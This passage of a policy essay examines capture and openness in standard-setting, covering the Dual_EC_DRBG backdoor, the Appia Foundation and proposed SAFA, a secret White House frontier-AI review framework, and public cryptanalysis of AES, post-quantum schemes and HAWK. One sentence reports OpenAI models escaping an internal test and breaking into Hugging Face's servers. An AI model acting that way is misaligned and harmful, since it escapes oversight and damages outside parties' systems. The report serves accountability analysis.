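It is debatable whether this was capture. Supporters said that browsers would support copy protection anyway, and that a common interface was safer than the plug-ins it replaced. But the case shows that membership may give objectors little influence. The objectors were members with good lawyers and a public record of their argument, and they lost to members who had more votes and a commercial reason to finish the standard.

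### The expert whom nobody could check

Dual_EC_DRBG is a more alarming case because the standard's text was public the whole time. It is a method for generating the random numbers that encryption software uses to make keys. NIST published it in June 2006 as one of four approved generators. Its two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q, came from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency.

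At each step the generator has a secret number r. It outputs most of the x-coordinate of the point rQ, and takes the x-coordinate of rP as its next internal state. Ordinarily nobody can work out the next state from the output. But if whoever chose the points knows a number d for which P = dQ, they can recover rQ from the output by trying about 65,000 candidates for the missing bits, and then multiply it by d. Since d(rQ) = r(dQ) = rP, this gives them the next state and so every later "random" number.

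Dan Brown and Scott Vanstone of Certicom had described this possibility in a patent application in January 2005, before NIST published the standard. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, then at Microsoft, showed it to a conference of cryptographers in August 2007. They did not accuse anyone of knowing d, and nobody outside the NSA has proved that the agency did. NIST kept the generator in the standard and did not advise against using it until September 2013, after newspapers reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden. It removed the generator in June 2015, nine years after publishing the standard and almost eight years after Shumow and Ferguson's presentation.

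Publication let outsiders find the flaw, but nobody with the power to withdraw the standard acted on it. NIST had relied on the NSA's expertise and did not insist on knowing where the points came from. An outside review in 2014 recommended that NIST strengthen its own cryptographic staff. A committee on frontier AI would be in much the same position if it accepted a developer's risk threshold without asking how the developer chose it. Government involvement also may not protect a standard from capture, since the suspect in this case was a government agency.

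### The Appia Foundation

Two new AI bodies will have to deal with these problems. The first is the Appia Foundation, which started with thirteen members. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the chip designer Arm supply models, platforms or computing. Ericsson, Mastercard, Mitsubishi Electric, Omron, Schneider Electric and Siemens use AI in industries from payments to energy. Nemko and Naaia help companies test and manage AI systems, and Armilla AI insures them. The list does not include Anthropic or any university, government or civil society group.

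This mixture is better than a group made up only of developers. A payments company that relies on someone else's model wants to know about the model's faults, and an insurer may have to pay for them. Yet none of the thirteen represents people outside the supply chain, such as someone denied a loan by an AI system. The Appia Foundation plans an advisory board to bring in academia, government and civil society, but the foundation's members will write the specifications.

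The specifications come in two layers. "Requirements and Guidance" covers what an organisation or system must do, and "Assessment Enablement" covers how an assessor evaluates it. A developer could pass its evidence to companies that build with its model. The specifications will be free, although some will refer to standards that other bodies sell. The foundation claims no regulatory authority and leaves its steering committee to decide whether to develop its own certification schemes. If it does, the same companies could write the criteria and control the scheme for certifying who has met them.

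The Joint Development Foundation, the part of the Linux Foundation that hosts Appia, supplies ready-made legal agreements for such projects. In the version that an Ethernet consortium adopted in 2024, each steering member appoints one person to the steering committee, which runs the project and approves new members. The committee tries to reach consensus. If it can't, a decision needs the votes of three quarters of the members who attend regularly, with one vote per company. General members can join any working group, but contributors can join only those the committee opens to them and have no vote when consensus fails. Anyone can appeal, but only to the chair and the same committee.

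Appia may have chosen different options, but if it follows this version and all thirteen founders sit on the committee, a contested decision needs ten votes, so any four members can block it. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Arm, for example, could together block a rule, but they could not pass one by themselves.

Fees are probably a minor obstacle, since one specialist's salary would cost far more. The *Membership* page of the UXL Foundation, another project with the same host, lists $20,000 a year for steering members, $5,000 for general members and nothing for contributors, plus dues to the Linux Foundation. I worry more about a disclosure clause that forbids members to make working-group discussions public without approval. An outsider reading a finished specification could not tell who had asked for a weaker test.

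Appia has so far published little text for outsiders to judge. It announced a white paper at its launch, and a roadmap from Nemko Digital (2026), a founding member, scheduled the full version and detailed specifications for August. In an undated FAQ, the foundation says the specifications are still being drafted and urges companies to join early, while they can influence the criteria. This is sensible advice for a company, but that influence creates a risk of capture for everyone else.

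### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The second body would be closer to a regulator. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a US organisation, funded mostly by industry, to test the most powerful AI systems before release. In September OpenAI confirmed that it, Anthropic and Google were working on the idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the body was provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) and that the companies now planned to proceed without government oversight.

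Google, OpenAI and Anthropic originally wanted the federal government to have a role. According to Stan, that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. 李 (2026), summarizing The Information's report in Chinese in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, adds that the heads of Meta and Nvidia had publicly opposed the idea, and that the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

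SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, turn the laboratories' voluntary promises into specific practices, and set qualifications for auditors. Its planners had not decided whether it should also run tests itself. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this testing, but some planners doubted that it had enough resources. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构* (2026) reports that the companies had approached Sriram Krishnan about becoming chief executive. Krishnan was a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and then advised the White House on AI until June 2026.

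SAFA is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes rules for US brokers and can fine or expel them. SAFA in its current form falls short of FINRA.

| | Appia | SAFA, as reported | FINRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls it | Member companies | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are setting it up | A board with more public than industry members |
| What it produces | Specifications for assessing AI systems | Standards for testing, incident reports and auditors | Binding rules of conduct for brokers |
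| Must companies join? | No | Undecided | Generally yes, to deal with the public |
| Penalties | None of its own | Not set out | Fines, suspension and expulsion |
| Government supervisor | None | None | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) |

Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, argues that FINRA's self-regulation works only because the SEC oversees it. The record of FINRA's predecessor supports this. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz noticed from public data that dealers in many leading Nasdaq shares almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide. FINRA's predecessor, the dealers' self-regulator, had legal powers and was supposed to police them, but it went easy on them. In 1996 the SEC censured it and made it commit $100 million to better supervision. SAFA would at present have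 no such agency above it.

Other critics doubt the motive. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them. The planners do not expect the first round of evaluations to cover Meta or many open-weight developers, so these developers would avoid the cost for now. But SAFA would define which models count as frontier models, so three competitors could later decide when these developers' obligations begin. Bill Gates has said that self-regulation is not enough for AI. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, an earlier industry group with overlapping founders, doubted that another organisation would solve the problem.

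In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) defends a private route, preferring independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator that the White House controls. The Dual_EC case gives some weight to the worry about government control, but three developers setting up their own authority are not independent either.

As of December 2026, the public reports describe a plan with a target date of the end of the year or early 2027, but contain little about how members would join or leave.

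### Remedies and their limits

Balance rules are the standard reply to the complaint that companies will outvote everyone else. The Joint Development Foundation's agreement includes a commitment to "balance" but no way to measure it. A firmer rule would cap each interest group's share of the votes, so that developers could not form a majority or block a decision alone. Such a cap would have helped in the conduit vote. It is harder to apply to AI because one company can belong to several groups. Google develops models, sells computing and uses AI in its own products, so it could plausibly be classed as a developer, a supplier or a user.

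A reserved seat is useless if the group it is meant for cannot afford to send anyone. The EU pays organisations representing consumers, workers, environmental interests and small businesses to take part in European standards work, though they cannot vote on the final text. SAFA's founders could easily go further, since five full-time specialists at $300,000 each would cost $1.5 million a year, less than 0.01% of the revenue of the large laboratory in the example above. An independent trustee should pay the specialists for fixed terms, because a company that can cancel an expert's salary has some influence over that expert.

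Publishing comments and votes would cost even less. On the IETF's public mailing lists, outsiders can already see which company asked for a change and whether anybody answered the objections. Companies may argue that their engineers would speak less frankly, or that a comment might reveal a weakness in a model. The committee could withhold the dangerous details and still publish who proposed what. A majority could still ignore good objections, as one did at the World Wide Web Consortium, but legislators and journalists would have a record of them.

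A government backstop is the only remedy here that can overrule a captured body. The agency providing it would need to approve the rules, see the test results and act on outside complaints, which takes staff who understand the subject. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) offers some of that expertise, drawing on three years of testing frontier models. But the institute, part of the British government, states that it is not seeking to mandate requirements, so if it told SAFA that a threshold was too lax, SAFA could ignore it.

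Antitrust law offers some protection against the cartel that Gomez describes, as the steel company found. It is less useful when developers agree on a weak rule that suits all of them, because the rule harms the public rather than a competitor. Too much fear of antitrust could also stop rivals from agreeing on worthwhile precautions. The White House tried to remove that fear in September 2026 with a voluntary accord that approved regular meetings among AI companies on safety standards. Austin calls this a "soft antitrust waiver" that officials could withdraw if they disliked how the companies coordinated, for example if the companies agreed to slow down. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) views the White House's voluntary approach more favourably, calling a commitment that it released with leading AI companies a positive step towards self-regulation.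 A law that protected published safety standards but not secret agreements would be more dependable than official tolerance.

### Whether closed drafting is captured less

A small closed group can keep companies from flooding the committee, but they can still try to persuade the drafters, which is easier when they meet them directly. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is the best example in favour of a closed group, because thirteen independent experts controlled the text and no company had a vote. Even so, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained in April 2025 that AI developers had been given dedicated workshops with the drafters, while civil society groups had fewer chances to speak.

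The other cases are less encouraging. The people responsible for the Dual_EC_DRBG standard trusted the NSA's expertise, so the agency did not need to win a vote. The proposed federal role in SAFA was dropped in private discussions after two of the industry's most powerful executives opposed it. When a process is closed, access to decision-makers matters more than it would in an open one, and the number of people on each side matters less. Large companies usually have both the access and the people.

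The Code's use of independent drafters is worth copying, but their independence did not depend on secrecy. A standards body could let experts with no financial tie to a developer decide the final wording, allow anyone to comment, and require the experts to publish their reasons for rejecting an objection. Companies would still supply most of the technical knowledge, so the experts would need access to models and enough staff to test the companies' claims.

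## Whether the public can read the rules

Publishing the reasons for a rule does little good if people cannot read the rule itself. Anyone can download the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice for free. ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard, costs about 200 Swiss francs. The US government has a seven-page framework for reviewing frontier models before release, which officials have shown to selected companies but refused to give to the public.

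### The accountability argument

People can hold a developer to a rule only if they know what the rule requires. Regulators can be short of staff or too friendly with the companies they supervise, as the Nasdaq dealers' self-regulator was, so courts, journalists, legislators and rival companies have to catch what regulators miss. If these outsiders cannot read the rule, the regulator is the only enforcer, and nobody else can tell whether it is doing its job.

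In its *Complaint* (2026) in a lawsuit over the White House framework, the US nonprofit Protect Democracy argues that Congress cannot oversee a programme whose terms it has not seen, and that courts cannot review an action they cannot identify. The complaint also says that a company inside the scheme cannot know what officials will ask of it, that a company outside cannot know why officials excluded it, and that the public cannot tell whether officials made a decision in the public interest or as a favour.

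The argument shows that whoever does the checking must be able to read the rule, but not that everyone must. A judge can read a sealed document, and a congressional committee can read a classified one. But secrecy rules out checking by people nobody thought to appoint. Christie and Schultz, the economists who noticed the Nasdaq dealers' unusual prices, worked from public data, and an agency would have been unlikely to put them on a list of cleared readers.

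Publishing a rule may also fail to make companies accountable. A journalist could read a rule against releasing models that help with biological weapons, but could not tell whether a company had complied without seeing its test scores. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, made this point about the White House framework. Neither the framework nor the government's evaluations are public, so outsiders cannot judge the benchmarks or whether companies meet them. If only the framework were published, outsiders could judge the benchmarks but still could not check compliance.

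In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. About six weeks later, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on the incident. On the same day, METR and Redwood Research, two independent evaluators, published their own analysis of about 1,300 transcripts from the AI agents. Readers learned a great deal about what had gone wrong, but as Protect Democracy pointed out, they could not tell whether the government's new review would test for this kind of failure.

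### Why many standards cost money

A paywall is a much weaker barrier than secrecy. ISO/IEC 42001 costs about four francs a page, which is trivial for an AI company and affordable for a newspaper. The licence is the bigger obstacle, because it covers one user and forbids sharing the text. A reporter who buys a copy can accuse a developer of breaking a clause, but readers cannot look up the clause without buying their own copy. Standards also refer to one another, so understanding one may require buying several.

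Standards bodies reply that sales pay for the work. Employers mostly cover the experts' time, but someone still has to pay for editors, committee secretariats and the systems that handle drafts and votes. If readers did not pay, the bodies would have to find another sponsor or charge participants more, and higher fees could make capture worse.

This is a reasonable argument for charging someone, but it does not show that readers have to pay. The IETF publishes its standards for free. Much of its money comes from the Internet Society, which gets most of its income from .org domain registrations. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, also publishes for free but charges its members. The largest companies pay the highest fees and get more votes, so this way of funding free access makes participation somewhat less equal.

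Governments could avoid this trade-off by paying for the few standards that matter most to AI safety. If ISO and its members sold 10,000 copies of ISO/IEC 42001 (an invented figure) at 200 francs each, they would take in two million francs. Even several times that amount would be a small item in a government's budget. The EU already spends about €4.2 million a year on grants to the four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental interests and workers in standard-setting, according to the European Commission.

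### When a standard has legal force

The case for free access is stronger when the law relies on a standard. In 2018 two nonprofits, Public.Resource.Org in California and Right to Know in Ireland, asked the European Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on the release of nickel from coated objects. The Commission refused because EU rules on access to documents protect commercial interests, including copyright. The EU's General Court upheld the refusal in 2021.

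On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned that judgment in *Public.Resource.Org v Commission*. The court had already held in 2016, in a dispute over defective building stone, that harmonised standards form part of EU law. Products that meet a harmonised standard are presumed to comply with the legal requirements it covers, so the text affects other people's rights. A parent who wants to know whether a toy is legal may need to read it. Because the rule of law requires that people can find out their rights and obligations, the court concluded that the public interest in disclosure overrode the standards bodies' commercial interests.

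The judgment entitles people to get the text of the standards from the Commission, but not to republish it. The court left copyright in standards in place, although its advocate general, who advises the judges, had argued that harmonised standards should not have it.

Many European standards reproduce international ones, so ISO and IEC went to court themselves in late 2024, asking the General Court to annul a Commission decision to release standards containing their text. The case, still pending in 2025, matters for AI because JTC 21 can adopt work from ISO and IEC's AI committee, and access to those standards could depend on who wrote them first.

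American courts reached a similar result on different grounds. ASTM, the National Fire Protection Association and another standards publisher sued Public.Resource.Org in 2013 for posting their standards online. Governments had incorporated many of these into law by reference, meaning that a regulation named the standard instead of repeating its text. In September 2023 a federal appeals court in Washington held in *ASTM v. Public.Resource.Org* that posting incorporated standards for non-commercial purposes was fair use, an exception to copyright.

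The judges gave several reasons. Public.Resource.Org made no profit, and its purpose was to tell people what the law was, not to produce good technical standards. Legal texts have a weak claim to copyright protection. Copying a whole standard was justified where all of it had become law. The publishers also could not show that years of free copies had seriously damaged their sales. This weakens the argument that free reading would bankrupt standards bodies, but only for standards that a nonprofit had already put online.

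The American ruling protects anyone who posts a copy they already have, but it does not require the government to supply one. Both rulings depend on the standard having legal force. The European judgment does not help readers of ISO/IEC 42001, because the Commission found that standard unsuitable for the AI Act's requirement on quality management. If insurers and corporate customers insisted on ISO/IEC 42001, it could become practically unavoidable for developers and still cost 200 francs to read.

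### Drafts and the European Ombudsman

EN 18286, the quality management standard, has had legal effect since the Commission cited it in October 2026, so the Commission should have to release it to anyone who asks. Corporate Europe Observatory wanted access much earlier. It complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. The complaint said the Commission was letting a committee, JTC 21, write AI rules without enough openness. Corporate Europe Observatory asked for the affiliations of the committee's experts, a list of consultants' clients, and the minutes and working documents.

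In September 2025 the Ombudsman opened an inquiry and asked the European Commission detailed questions. The Commission replied that the 2024 judgment covers a standard only after it is cited in the Official Journal, because an uncited standard has no legal effect. It said that experts' contributions, agendas and minutes are not law either. It argued that it had to refuse to disclose them because disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

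This reading of the judgment is plausible, since nobody has to obey a draft. But it means the public can read the text only after the main decisions have been made. The Commission pointed out that anyone can comment during the public enquiry. Outsiders can then object to a weak requirement, but they still cannot find out who weakened it.

Outsiders cannot check the competing claims about who sits on the committee. Corporate Europe Observatory found that companies and consultancies made up 55% of the members it identified. The European Commission cited a questionnaire by the committee's own inclusiveness group, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. Both could be true if some consultants described themselves as independent. But the questionnaire results are on a platform that requires a login, and even there the only affiliation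 recorded for each expert is the national body that appointed them. The committee's code of conduct also forbids participants to reveal who else was present, or whom they worked for, when they use information from a meeting without prior consent.

An Ombudsman can criticise an institution and recommend changes but cannot order them. The Commission also says it does not hold most of the documents at issue, so even if it wanted to disclose them, it would need the cooperation of CEN and CENELEC, which are private organisations.

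### The order behind the White House framework

European outsiders at least know they will eventually be able to read the finished standards. The United States took a different approach to frontier models in 2026. On 21 May President Trump called off the signing of an executive order on AI because he worried that it could weaken America's technological lead. The Next Web reported that the draft required a 90-day review before release. On 2 June he signed a milder version, Executive Order 14409, which O'Brien reported for the Associated Press let developers volunteer their models for up to 30 days of government vetting.

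The order gave agencies 60 days to produce a classified process for testing models and setting the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". In the same 60 days, they also had to produce a voluntary framework, which the order did not classify. The framework would explain how a developer finds out whether its model is covered, how it gives the government access, and how the developer and the government choose "trusted partners" who may use the model early. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes the drafters as a group led by the National Security Agency, the agency behind the suspect points in Dual_EC_DRBG.

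The order stated that it did not authorise a licensing system. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models worldwide within hours. Officials restored access to Mythos 5 for some trusted partners on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. On 26 June, OpenAI also limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request.

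The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these actions made the framework voluntary in name only. The think tank is a critic of the administration. The controls on Anthropic also came before the framework existed, so they do not show what it requires, but they give every developer a strong reason to cooperate. If companies follow a rule because they fear the government's other powers, it needs about as much scrutiny as a binding one.

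### What leaked

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished its AI framework on time. An official told reporters that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft.

The next day officials reviewed the text with a group of companies at the White House. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies among them. A later report, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026), found that the administration had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its discussions. Both accounts can be true if only a few small companies took part.

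Axios' *Scoop* (2026) published the main points that day, based on accounts from people briefed on the meetings. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either. During the 30-day review, companies would limit their own employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and keep detailed logs of who used it. Several officials would take part in the review, with no single agency in charge. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release.

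According to Axios, the White House's AI vetting plan exempts open models and says that nothing in it should be read as restricting them after their release. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported the same exemption in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*. The exemption is debatable because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. There may be a good reason for it, such as to avoid driving users to Chinese open models. The public could debate the exemption only because somebody leaked it, and still has no official explanation to assess.

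### The letters

On 3 August, the day of the White House's announcement, five senators wrote to the administration, mainly about predictability (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). They argued that customers who think Washington may cut off an American model without notice, under rules they cannot read, will plan around that risk and may choose a Chinese model instead. The senators mentioned that one Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the action against Anthropic. This is weak evidence because share prices move for many reasons, but the general worry is sensible.

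The senators asked nine questions and wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. They asked which legal powers the administration would use, which officials would decide, whether independent experts could take part in the testing, and how an affected company could submit technical evidence and appeal. The administration could answer almost all of this without revealing how to defeat a safeguard.

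On 9 September, 28 organisations sent a letter of their own. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the group, which ranged from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. They asked the president to publish the framework, arguing that showing it only to the largest AI companies could encourage regulatory capture and hurt smaller and open-source laboratories. They also wanted Congress to have the full text while working on legislation. They conceded that there "may be legitimate reasons to withhold some portions" for confidentiality or national security, but argued that the government still had a duty to disclose the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details.

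Keeping the terms of review secret most hurts small companies building closed models, because they have to guess what reviewers will want. Developers of open models are exempt from the review, so they lose little by not knowing its terms. But secrecy can still hurt makers of open-source software, because trusted partners get early access to powerful models and, as Protect Democracy noted, independent and open-source developers seem to have no way to become partners.

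### The lawsuit and the government's reasons

Protect Democracy had asked for the documents on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request records from federal agencies, and it sued on 1 September. In *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026), the group agrees that frontier models need rigorous testing but objects to officials deciding without oversight from Congress or the public which companies may release their products.

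The government sent 132 pages of records in mid-September. The AI critic Gary Marcus, who saw them, wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that they revealed the framework only "very partly". The two sides agreed that month on a narrower request, but the government then declined to produce the key documents, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), from the small news site Bot Mutiny, describes the index that officials sent on 30 October to justify withholding all 30 records in full.

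| Withheld record | Pages | Date (2026) | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | National security, a cybersecurity information-sharing law, and privileges for internal advice |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May | Privileges for internal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies identifying trusted partners | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | National security, the same cybersecurity law, and confidential business information |

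Some of these reasons are stronger than others. The government says the names of trusted partners come from customer lists that companies submitted in confidence, and companies understandably may not want to publish their customers. The claim about legal authority is weaker because the record that officials identified as covering it was a draft from nine days before the president signed the order. The public still has no final document explaining which law allows the scheme.

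The national security claim also seems to conflict with the White House official's description of the framework in August as unclassified, because the exemption the government cited covers only properly classified information. Somebody may have classified the framework later, or the official may have been wrong. A judge could read the text in private and decide whether the exemption applies, but Bot Mutiny found no such ruling in the documents it reviewed.

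The best argument for secrecy, raised in The Next Web's article *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret*, is that a published review process could tell sophisticated adversaries what the government does and does not check. The article replies that the government can disclose a review's existence, timetable and management without publishing the tests. Protect Democracy had already accepted that distinction by not asking for the classified benchmarks or thresholds.

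CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* confirmed that the text was still unpublished on 10 September, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, confirmed the same for 13 October. It had still not been released by early December. However, the deadlines for the separate accord that AI companies signed with the White House in September were public, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

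The government could have released the framework with the sensitive passages blacked out, as agencies often do, but it said it could not separate out any part of the seven pages for release. Yet the public June order already gives the length of the review and the role of trusted partners.

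## What outside scrutiny finds: evidence from cryptography and network security

Accountability would be a good reason to publish the White House framework even if the text contained no mistakes. Openness may also have a technical benefit, because outsiders can point out mistakes the drafters missed. Cryptography is the best field for checking this claim, because some of its standards were public from the first draft, others stayed secret for decades, and researchers have since attacked both.

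### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a language teacher in Paris, published six requirements for military ciphers. One was that a cipher should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. An army cannot keep a cipher's design secret when thousands of soldiers use it, but it can change the key after the enemy captures a copy. Cryptographers now apply Kerckhoffs's principle to any system: it should stay secure even when attackers know everything about it except a small secret that its users can replace. Relying on attackers not knowing how a system works is called security through obscurity.

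Kerckhoffs told designers to prepare for a leak, which is different from telling them to publish. The case for publishing also assumes that outsiders will read the design, find its flaws and report them before anyone depends on it. If so, published designs should lose most of their flaws before use, while flaws in secret designs should remain until someone leaks or extracts the design. The assumption could fail if no competent person reads the design, or if the person who finds a flaw exploits it instead of reporting it.

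### Inviting people to break the candidates

NIST chose AES, the US government's current standard cipher, through an open competition. The agency called for proposals in 1997, accepted 15 the next year, cut them to five in 1999 and picked a Belgian design, Rijndael, in October 2000. The rival teams had a strong incentive to attack one another's work. Cryptographers found a weakness in Deutsche Telekom's entry at the same conference where its designers presented it. *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (Bernstein, 2023) cites an estimate that about a third of the candidates were broken within a year.

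AES became a standard in 2001 and now protects much of the world's data. The cryptographer Matthew Green writes in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that the deployed version has withstood every serious attack, including much private testing by the NSA. In 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model spent about a week and $100,000 on the cipher. The model sped up the best attack of its type by a factor of 200 to 800, but only against a version with seven of the cipher's ten rounds of scrambling. The attack also requires the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages chosen by the attacker, which is impossible in practice.

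The AES competition missed a weakness to timing attacks, in which an attacker learns the key by measuring how long encryption takes. NIST's final report said that the table lookups in AES software were not vulnerable to these attacks, but researchers recovered AES keys this way in 2005. The reviewers had been wrong about how computers would run the cipher, though its mathematics was sound.

NIST later used the same method to look for algorithms that could resist quantum computers, and in 2017 it posted 69 complete submissions. Bernstein counted how many of them researchers had broken by November 2023. He called a submission broken if an attack on its smallest proposed version was known to be easier than guessing a 128-bit AES key.

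| Group of submissions | Number | Known breaks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All complete submissions | 69 | 33 | 48% |
| Unbroken at the end of the first round | 48 | 12 | 25% |
| Of those, chosen by NIST for the second round | 28 | 10 | 36% |
| Of those, not chosen | 20 | 2 | 10% |

Outsiders broke 21 schemes in the first round, which lasted about 13 months. That is a strong result for public review, but a quarter of the schemes that survived the round were broken later, so a year of scrutiny by cryptographers worldwide had missed many serious flaws.

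The schemes NIST selected were broken more often than those it passed over. Bernstein calculates that a random selection from the 48 schemes would do this badly less than 1% of the time, but he warns that the breaks were not independent, since four of the ten happened together. One of his hypotheses is that NIST favoured fast schemes and that fast schemes tend to be weaker. Another is that selection drew more attackers to a scheme. If so, some of the schemes NIST rejected may be just as weak, and no one has checked.

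### Rainbow and SIKE

Two of the breaks came very late. Rainbow, a digital signature scheme from 2005, was one of three signature finalists when Ward Beullens of IBM attacked it in 2022. *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop* describes an attack that guesses a vector and solves a system of equations, which reveals part of the secret key if the guess was good. Each attempt takes about three and a half hours and roughly one in 15 succeeds, so the attack takes an average of 53 hours on an ordinary laptop. Those figures are for the smallest version in the second round. The designers had since enlarged it, which made the attack an estimated 256 times harder, or about a year and a half on the same laptop, but the larger version was still far too weak to standardise.

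SIKE, a scheme for agreeing on encryption keys, was based on a protocol from 2011. NIST moved it to a fourth round of evaluation in early July 2022. Before the end of the month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven in Belgium had posted code that recovered a key in about 62 minutes on a single processor core. They cut this to about ten minutes in the final version of their paper, *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH*. The central idea of the attack came from a theorem that the mathematician Ernst Kani had published in 1997, 14 years before SIKE's underlying protocol appeared.

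A pseudonymous user announced the attack on NIST's public mailing list (Doge Protocol, 2022, *Key recovery attack on SIDH*). Fourteen minutes later, David Jao, one of the protocol's inventors, replied that the result was legitimate and congratulated the attackers. Google and Cloudflare had tested SIKE on real web traffic in 2019, but they combined it with a conventional method, so breaking SIKE alone would not have exposed anyone's data.

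### HAWK

HAWK's designers submitted it to NIST's competition for additional signature schemes. Its signatures were short and quick to compute. On 14 May 2026, after 18 months of evaluation, NIST advanced it to the third round with eight others (NIST, *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*, 2026). NIST's report, as reproduced in the slides *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026), praised HAWK's performance and encouraged more analysis of its security.

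An Anthropic researcher used several copies of Claude Mythos Preview to look for an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme. The researcher knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas. One copy dismissed the key idea as infeasible before another found a way to use it. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

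HAWK hides its key in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Claude found a symmetry of this grid that nobody had exploited. Straznickas and Weis at Anthropic prove that an attacker can use it to turn a problem in *n* dimensions into a series of problems in about *n*/2 dimensions. The work needed to solve such problems grows exponentially with the dimension, so the attack roughly halves the bits of security. For HAWK-256, a small version that the designers had offered as a challenge, the expected number of operations needed to recover the key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million.

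The versions meant for real use remained impractical to attack. The designers could have repaired HAWK by doubling the key size, but that would have removed most of its advantage over its rivals. Anthropic told the designers in June and published on 28 July. The Hacker News (2026) reported that they confirmed the result and withdrew HAWK the next day. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so no product had to change.

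The process also exposed smaller errors. *Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security of HAWK* (Dao, 2026) showed that HAWK lacked some of the protections its specification claimed against maliciously chosen public keys. Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues (2026) posted an attack on 25 June that turned out to be wrong. By 5 July they had acknowledged miscounting one set of mathematical objects, and they thanked the HAWK team for its responses. A secret evaluation could have caught the same mistake only if the evaluators happened to include someone who could spot it.

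### Attacking a draft protocol

The TLS protocol encrypts connections between browsers and websites. For its first two decades, researchers mostly studied each version after it was in use. They published a series of attacks between 2011 and 2016, and engineers patched one version after another. Kenny Paterson and Thyla van der Merwe reviewed this history in 2016 and described the cycle as design, release, break and patch.

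The IETF looked for flaws in TLS 1.3 before releasing it. Its working group posted 28 drafts between April 2014 and August 2018 and invited academics to analyse them. Several teams built formal models, which let a computer search every sequence of messages that the model allows. Cas Cremers and colleagues modelled the tenth draft together with a proposed way for users to identify themselves after a connection had begun. They found that an attacker could impersonate a user to a server. The working group changed the design in the next draft, so no browser had to fix the flaw.

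Outside review of TLS 1.3 did not catch everything. In 2019, seven months after the standard was published, Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron showed that in some set-ups an attacker could trick a computer into opening a secure connection to itself. The earlier proofs had assumed that each machine would act only as a client or only as a server, but some machines did both. Still, TLS 1.3 has had a much better record than its predecessors, though drafting it took more than four years.

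### Three secret ciphers

The designers of Europe's digital phone and radio systems kept their ciphers secret. A5/1 protected calls on GSM, the phone network that spread across most of the world in the 1990s. GEA-1 protected early mobile data. TEA1 was one of several ciphers for TETRA, a radio system used by police forces, railways and power companies.

| | A5/1 | GEA-1 | TEA1 |
|---|---|---|---|
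| Date of design or standard | 1987 | 1998 | 1995 |
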